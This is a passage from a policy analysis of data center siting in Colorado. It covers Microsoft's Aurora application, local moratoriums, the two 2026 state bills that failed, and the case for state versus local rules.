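The neighbors have a better complaint about how late they found out. Aurora has 10 days to mail its notices, so letters about an October filing should have gone out by November 10. Perhaps nobody in Join Unite was entitled to one, or the city didn't count the application as received until later. It is also unclear whether council members knew about the application when they voted on October 26 and November 23. If they did, they could have discussed it in public before passing a moratorium that seems not to have affected it.

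### Does the moratorium apply?

Indirect but fairly consistent evidence suggests that the moratorium spares Microsoft, though confirming this would require checking the wording of the ordinance. The Denver Focal described the application as having "slipped in just before the moratorium took effect", and on December 1 Harford reported that Microsoft was moving forward. Amy Wiles also spoke as though the city couldn't simply refuse. "I hope that we can find a way to compromise," she told The Denver Focal, adding that Microsoft might find space a little farther from its Windler neighbors.

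As of early December, the city had not approved Microsoft's application or announced a date for a decision. Even under the old rules, staff could reject the site plan, and the council could call up the decision for review.

The 750-foot rule due before the council on December 7 would fit this site well if it applied. Wiles said the rule deliberately covers residentially zoned land as well as existing homes. Otherwise, a developer could build a data center on empty land and someone could later build houses right beside it. The land across the street from the 56th Avenue site may be zoned for homes that nobody has built yet.

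Suppose Microsoft's 260 acres form a rectangle between 56th and 60th avenues, half a mile from south to north and about 4,300 feet from east to west. Suppose also that the only residentially zoned land is across 56th. The rule would forbid data centers on the southern 750 feet and leave about 186 acres, more than five times what 1.5 million square feet would cover, so Microsoft could comply and still build everything. But nearly all of the remaining land would be within half a mile of the residential zone, so the project would need a conditional use and therefore a public hearing.

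The hearing would therefore matter more to Microsoft than the 750 feet would. If land to the east is also zoned residential, the buildable area would be smaller, but that would not change this conclusion much.

The new rule probably won't bind Microsoft, because the company applied first. The council could try to apply it anyway by claiming an immediate danger to health or safety, but it would face the same legal risks as it would have over Trident. According to The Denver Focal, the council is also considering limits on vibration and low-frequency noise. These might well apply to Microsoft if they covered every business in the city.

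Microsoft could also voluntarily move the buildings farther from the houses. By the simple formula for how sound fades with distance, equipment 2,000 feet from a house is 20 decibels quieter than the same equipment at 200 feet, which most people would hear as about a quarter as loud. On a tract half a mile deep, the company could get much of that benefit without buying more land. It might object that the south side is the best place for a substation or road connection, which could be checked only against its drawings.

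### What Join Unite is asking for

Bergander asked for a plain-language summary of the site plan, which he described to The Denver Focal as "a Reader's Digest version." He also asked whether this is "just the first building of five buildings". The question is reasonable, given the gap between the two published sizes. If the 1.5 million square feet covers a full campus of four buildings, that is one fewer than he suggested.

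He also wants what he called the zoning committee, presumably the planning commission, to commit to a number of buildings. This will be harder to get. Microsoft would need further approval to add a building that isn't on its site plan, but an ordinary approval doesn't stop it from asking. The planning director probably can't cap future buildings as a condition of approval either. A binding limit would more likely come from a change to the master plan or a written agreement that Microsoft signs voluntarily.

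Tara Miller wants the state to step in. Zimmerman thinks the project "belongs further out", while Wiles wants Microsoft to move a little farther from homes. Shifting the buildings a few hundred yards within the same tract might satisfy Wiles but not Zimmerman.

Join Unite could register with the city as a neighborhood group, if it qualifies and hasn't already done so. The city would then mail it notices if it is within a mile of the site, and it could request a neighborhood meeting for some types of application. Microsoft's presentation at such a meeting would provide much of what Bergander asked for.

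In Cheyenne, about 100 miles north of Aurora, Microsoft previously presented its design, energy and water plans on display boards, talked to residents in person, and posted the boards online for people who couldn't attend. It has so far given the public much less in Aurora. Microsoft didn't respond to The Denver Focal's requests for comment for either article, and the city's planning staff don't seem to have publicly explained the timing.

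## Would state rules work better than city-by-city decisions?

State rules would probably work better than local ones for electricity costs, public reporting and low-frequency noise. Cities are better placed to decide where a data center should go, which was the main issue in Aurora. So Tara Miller of Join Unite was partly right when she told The Denver Focal that the "patchwork approach" isn't working. The state might help Aurora most by changing the state law on pending applications, which no city can change.

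### The local rules of 2026

At least 18 Colorado cities and towns have passed moratoriums, according to a Colorado Municipal League count in Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026). That is about 7% of the league's 269 members. In May, Denver7 reported that the City of Denver had found that 71% of Colorado cities had no specific rules for data centers. Many of those cities may never have had an application.

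| Place | Approach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | One-year moratorium | Ends May 21, 2027 |
| Jefferson County | Ten-month moratorium | Ends around spring 2027 |
| Larimer County | Moratorium, extended twice | Ends February 25, 2027 |
| Longmont | Ban on data centers above 100 megawatts | No end date reported |
| Weld County | Code ordinance approved in April 2026 | Includes or accompanies a low-frequency noise limit |
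| Colorado Springs | Staff approval of Project Taurus | Upheld by the planning commission in July 2026 |

Denver's moratorium covers permits and site plans for data centers that would be the main use of a property. It exempts the CoreSite building already under construction but applies to two more the company plans, according to The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months*. One council member thought the city had approved the first building under a general category for storage and trade.

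Larimer County's pause on data centers was due to end in August 2026, but in July the commissioners extended it by six months. It applies only outside cities and towns, and nobody had applied to build a data center at a specific site there. Law Week Colorado's *Data centers in Colorado* describes Weld County's rules, though the Federation of American Scientists also lists Weld among the counties with moratoriums.

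Colorado Springs, by contrast, let Project Taurus move forward. The 50-megawatt data center is expected to cost about $700 million. Boulard (2026) reported in *Project Taurus Data Center in Colorado Springs Moves Forward Despite Complaints* that the planning commission's hearing lasted nearly 16 hours and that opponents planned to appeal to the city council.

A developer with a 110-megawatt project would therefore face a ban in Longmont, a pause in Denver, and possibly a staff decision in Colorado Springs. These differences can be reasonable, because a former chip plant and a field beside new houses call for different decisions. But several planning departments are wasting effort by using their pauses to study the same technical questions about generators, cooling and noise, and few are likely to employ an acoustics expert.

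### Do restrictions push projects elsewhere?

Local rules would protect some residents at the expense of others if restrictions in one city sent data centers to the next. The Colorado Sun compared data center construction in the West to a balloon that bulges in one place when held back in another. But no public report seems to identify a Colorado project that left one community because of a moratorium and applied in another.

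Aurora's projects aren't good evidence for the theory either. Microsoft applied there five months after neighboring Denver began its pause, but it had probably owned the land since 2022. Trident fits the theory better, but Vantage began looking elsewhere before Aurora passed a moratorium, and it hasn't named a new site.

Taxes may matter more than zoning when a company chooses a state. Howard Geller of the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project said in Booth (2026), *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?*, that more than 30 other states offer incentives Colorado lacks, and that developers of the largest data centers tend to build where subsidies are available. Industry representatives called tax breaks a prerequisite for substantial investment, according to Westword's *Both Colorado Data Center Bills Rejected in Final Days* (2026). That seems too strong, because Colorado has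 no state tax exemption for data centers, yet the Federation of American Scientists counts five of at least 100 megawatts proposed or under construction there. Local tax deals may have helped, though.

### Who controls what

Colorado already divides responsibility for data centers. The Public Utilities Commission regulates Xcel, and the state health department issues air permits for backup generators. Cities and counties control land use, and local water utilities set the terms of water service. Both the state and the cities limit noise.

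This leaves gaps. The commission doesn't set rates for city-owned utilities such as Colorado Springs Utilities, so Xcel's proposed large-load tariff wouldn't help that utility's customers. The tariff also doesn't deal with water or the effects on neighbors, as Michael Hiatt of the environmental law group Earthjustice pointed out to The Colorado Sun (2026). A city planning director can review a building's height and location but has no say over who pays for its power lines.

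### The two bills that died

The legislature considered two competing bills in 2026. The main terms below come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Large-Load Data Centers* (2026), which summarizes the regulation bill as introduced, and Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1030* (2026), a nonpartisan analysis of the incentive bill.

| | Senate Bill 26-102 | House Bill 26-1030 |
|---|---|---|
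| Purpose | Regulate large data centers | Attract data centers with a tax exemption |
| Main sponsors | Sen. Cathy Kipp, Rep. Kyle Brown | Reps. Alex Valdez and Monica Duran, Sen. Kyle Mullica |
| Projects covered | New data centers above 30 megawatts, or several totaling more than 60 | Projects investing at least $250 million within five years |
| Electricity | 15-year contracts to pay for infrastructure, and enough renewable power to match yearly use from 2031 | No "unreasonable" costs for other customers |
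| State sales and use tax | No exemption | Full exemption on qualifying purchases for 20 years, with possible extensions |
| Local governments | Model codes by June 2027 and a site assessment with each application | No limits on local regulation |
| Supporters | Environmental and consumer groups | Business and technology groups |
| Final committee vote | Killed 9–0 on May 11 | Killed 11–2 on May 7 |

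Senate Bill 102 also addressed a weakness of yearly renewable targets. A data center can meet a yearly target by buying extra solar power at midday, even if it runs partly on gas at night. Hourly matching requires it to have enough renewable power to cover its use in each hour. The bill would have required as much hourly matching as the utilities commission found feasible.

The bill's size threshold would have covered Trident, even at the low estimate of 115 megawatts, and probably a single Microsoft building. It might not have covered CoreSite, the subject of Denver's best-known data center dispute. CoreSite's first building uses about 18 megawatts, and estimates for the full campus range from 60 to 75. At 60 megawatts, the campus would have fallen just short of the bill's threshold for a group.

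The incentive bill would have cost the state an estimated $29 million in tax revenue in its second budget year, $59.1 million in its third, and more in later years. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on how many companies would come. Earthjustice's *Colorado Advocates* reported that critics objected to giving up the money when the state faced a budget shortfall of nearly $1 billion. Governor Jared Polis supported a permanent exemption and compared data centers to factories, which already have one.

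The bills split the Democrats, who control the legislature. The industry argued that strict energy and water rules would drive developers away, while environmental groups objected to subsidizing more electricity demand, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers kill bid to regulate data center industry* (2026). The bills drew 196 lobbyists, who registered positions for 150 clients.

In the last days of the session, Kipp proposed a compromise that paired a limited tax incentive with environmental rules. It included limits on diesel backup generators, according to TSS Colorado's *Death of second data-center bill ends all talk of incentives or safeguards*. Other lawmakers told her they didn't want to consider such a large rewrite so late, and she asked the committee to kill her bill. The 9–0 vote is therefore poor evidence that all nine senators opposed regulating data centers.

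The Federation of American Scientists suggests that poor understanding of data centers' effects may have contributed to both defeats. Better data might have helped, but it wouldn't have settled whether to give tax breaks to some of the world's richest companies.

### The 2027 session

Slevin (2026) reported in *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* that lawmakers expect to consider proposals in 2027 ranging from a moratorium to tax incentives. According to Focal News, the session opens on January 11, and Kipp and Brown are preparing a new bill that starts from their failed compromise. Kipp also expects a competing bill with incentives, although Valdez is leaving the legislature because of term limits.

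Representative Junie Joseph is drafting a moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centers that would last until the state adopts comprehensive rules. How the bill defines "hyperscale" will matter in Aurora. If the threshold is 100 megawatts per building, a single Microsoft building might fall just below it, while the full campus would be far above it. Lawmakers could count the whole campus, much as Senate Bill 102 did with its 60-megawatt threshold, to keep companies from avoiding the limit by building in phases.

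Governor-elect Phil Weiser wants a bill regulating data centers to be among the first he signs. He is open to tax incentives in communities losing coal plants but doesn't want to force data centers on towns that oppose them. His support makes a law more likely than it was in 2026 but doesn't resolve the dispute over incentives.

### A proposal to measure first

In August 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed mandatory reporting for data centers that use at least 10 megawatts. Each month, operators would tell the state health department:

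- their average and peak electricity use
- how much power they generated on site, and from what sources
- how much water they used and discharged

An operator could be fined up to $10,000 per violation. One that missed three months in a row, or four in a year, would get a notice from the state. If it didn't respond within 90 days, it could lose eligibility for future grid connections. Losing eligibility would probably matter more than the fine, at least to a company that wanted to expand.

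Data centers within three miles of homes, schools or farmland would also have to monitor air and temperature continuously at the edge of the site. The proposal requires thermometers upwind and downwind but only one air monitor, which could miss the exhaust when the wind blew away from it. A separate two-year study would examine low-frequency noise and its effects on people and livestock.

The public would see air and temperature readings almost immediately, and electricity and water figures within 60 days. But the state could combine the electricity and water figures by county to protect trade secrets. A county total might help a utility plan for a drought, but it wouldn't show Windler residents how much water the data center next door uses.

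Measurements taken at a data center would also come too late to influence the decision to approve it. They could improve later decisions, because a city could compare a developer's promises with results from similar data centers. Before approval, neighbors need a binding forecast of power use, generator testing and noise. The site assessment in Senate Bill 102 might have provided one, depending on what it had to include.

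In October the federation published a second memo, *Standardize Data Center Development to Benefit Colorado Communities* (2026), which argues for a single state bill covering economic development and the environment. It calls local moratoriums a temporary approach that could deprive communities of the benefits of data centers, especially rural communities losing coal jobs. That is a fair concern for a town that wants a data center, but it is less relevant to Windler, where neighbors mainly wanted this one built somewhere else.

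### The case for local control

Local officials know things that a statewide rule could easily fail to account for. Baxtel quotes Jefferson County Commissioner Rachel Zenzinger as wanting to study how data centers would affect the area where houses meet fire-prone wildland. Aurora's water utility had already discouraged evaporative cooling through its own standards. Denver Water supports reporting of water use, but Rocky Mountain Voice quotes it as approaching statewide policy on local matters "with great caution".

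Residents can also reach a city council more easily than the state legislature. Aurora's mayor turned against Trident within a week of the September protest, when the legislature wasn't in regular session. At the Capitol, the neighbors would have been a small group among 150 lobbying clients.

But city officials answer only to residents inside the city limits, which run through Green Valley Ranch. A city also collects tax revenue from a data center while people outside the city live with some of the noise and exhaust and pay some of the electricity costs.

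The greatest risk of a state law is that it could override stricter local rules. In 2016, the Colorado Supreme Court struck down Longmont's ban on fracking, a method of drilling for oil and gas, because it conflicted with state law. A law that declared data centers a matter of statewide concern could threaten Longmont's newer ban or Aurora's proposed 750-foot rule.

Neither 2026 bill appears to have done that. The incentive bill left local regulation alone, and the regulation bill mostly added requirements. A future law could avoid the problem by setting minimum standards and stating that cities may go further. Developers would still face different rules in different places, but residents everywhere would have some protection.

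### What a state law could have changed in Aurora

Senate Bill 102 probably wouldn't have kept Trident away from houses. Its summary mentions no minimum distance, and the model codes that might have suggested one weren't due until June 2027.

Earlier notice was more achievable. The bill required hearings and outreach before an application, but only in "disproportionately impacted" communities, a state category meant for places with heavier social or environmental burdens. A new development like Windler might not qualify. Kipp's compromise may have gone further. Pagosa Daily Post's *Why Did the Data Center Bill Have to Die?* quotes her as saying it sought public engagement before permitting. A rule requiring developers to notify everyone within a mile and hold a meeting before filing would have addressed the complaint about being blindsided. Aurora could adopt such a rule, but a state law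 would also protect residents of cities without one.

The state could also add a low-frequency noise limit to its existing statute. Aurora could set its own limit, as Weld County has, but a state limit would mean each city didn't have to do the research itself. The utilities commission already has the authority it needs over Xcel to protect electricity bills, so a new law would mainly make those protections harder to weaken and extend them to other utilities.

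Only the legislature can fix the race to file, because the state law on pending applications creates it. Lawmakers could delay that law's protection for very large data centers until the developer has notified the neighbors and held a public meeting. No such change appears in the summaries of the 2026 bills. The change would need careful limits, since the same law protects homeowners and small builders from a council that changes its mind during a review.

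A statewide moratorium could also lead developers to rush to file applications before it took effect, unless it covered pending applications. They may have time to do so, because Joseph's plan became public more than a month before the session opens and a bill can take months to pass.
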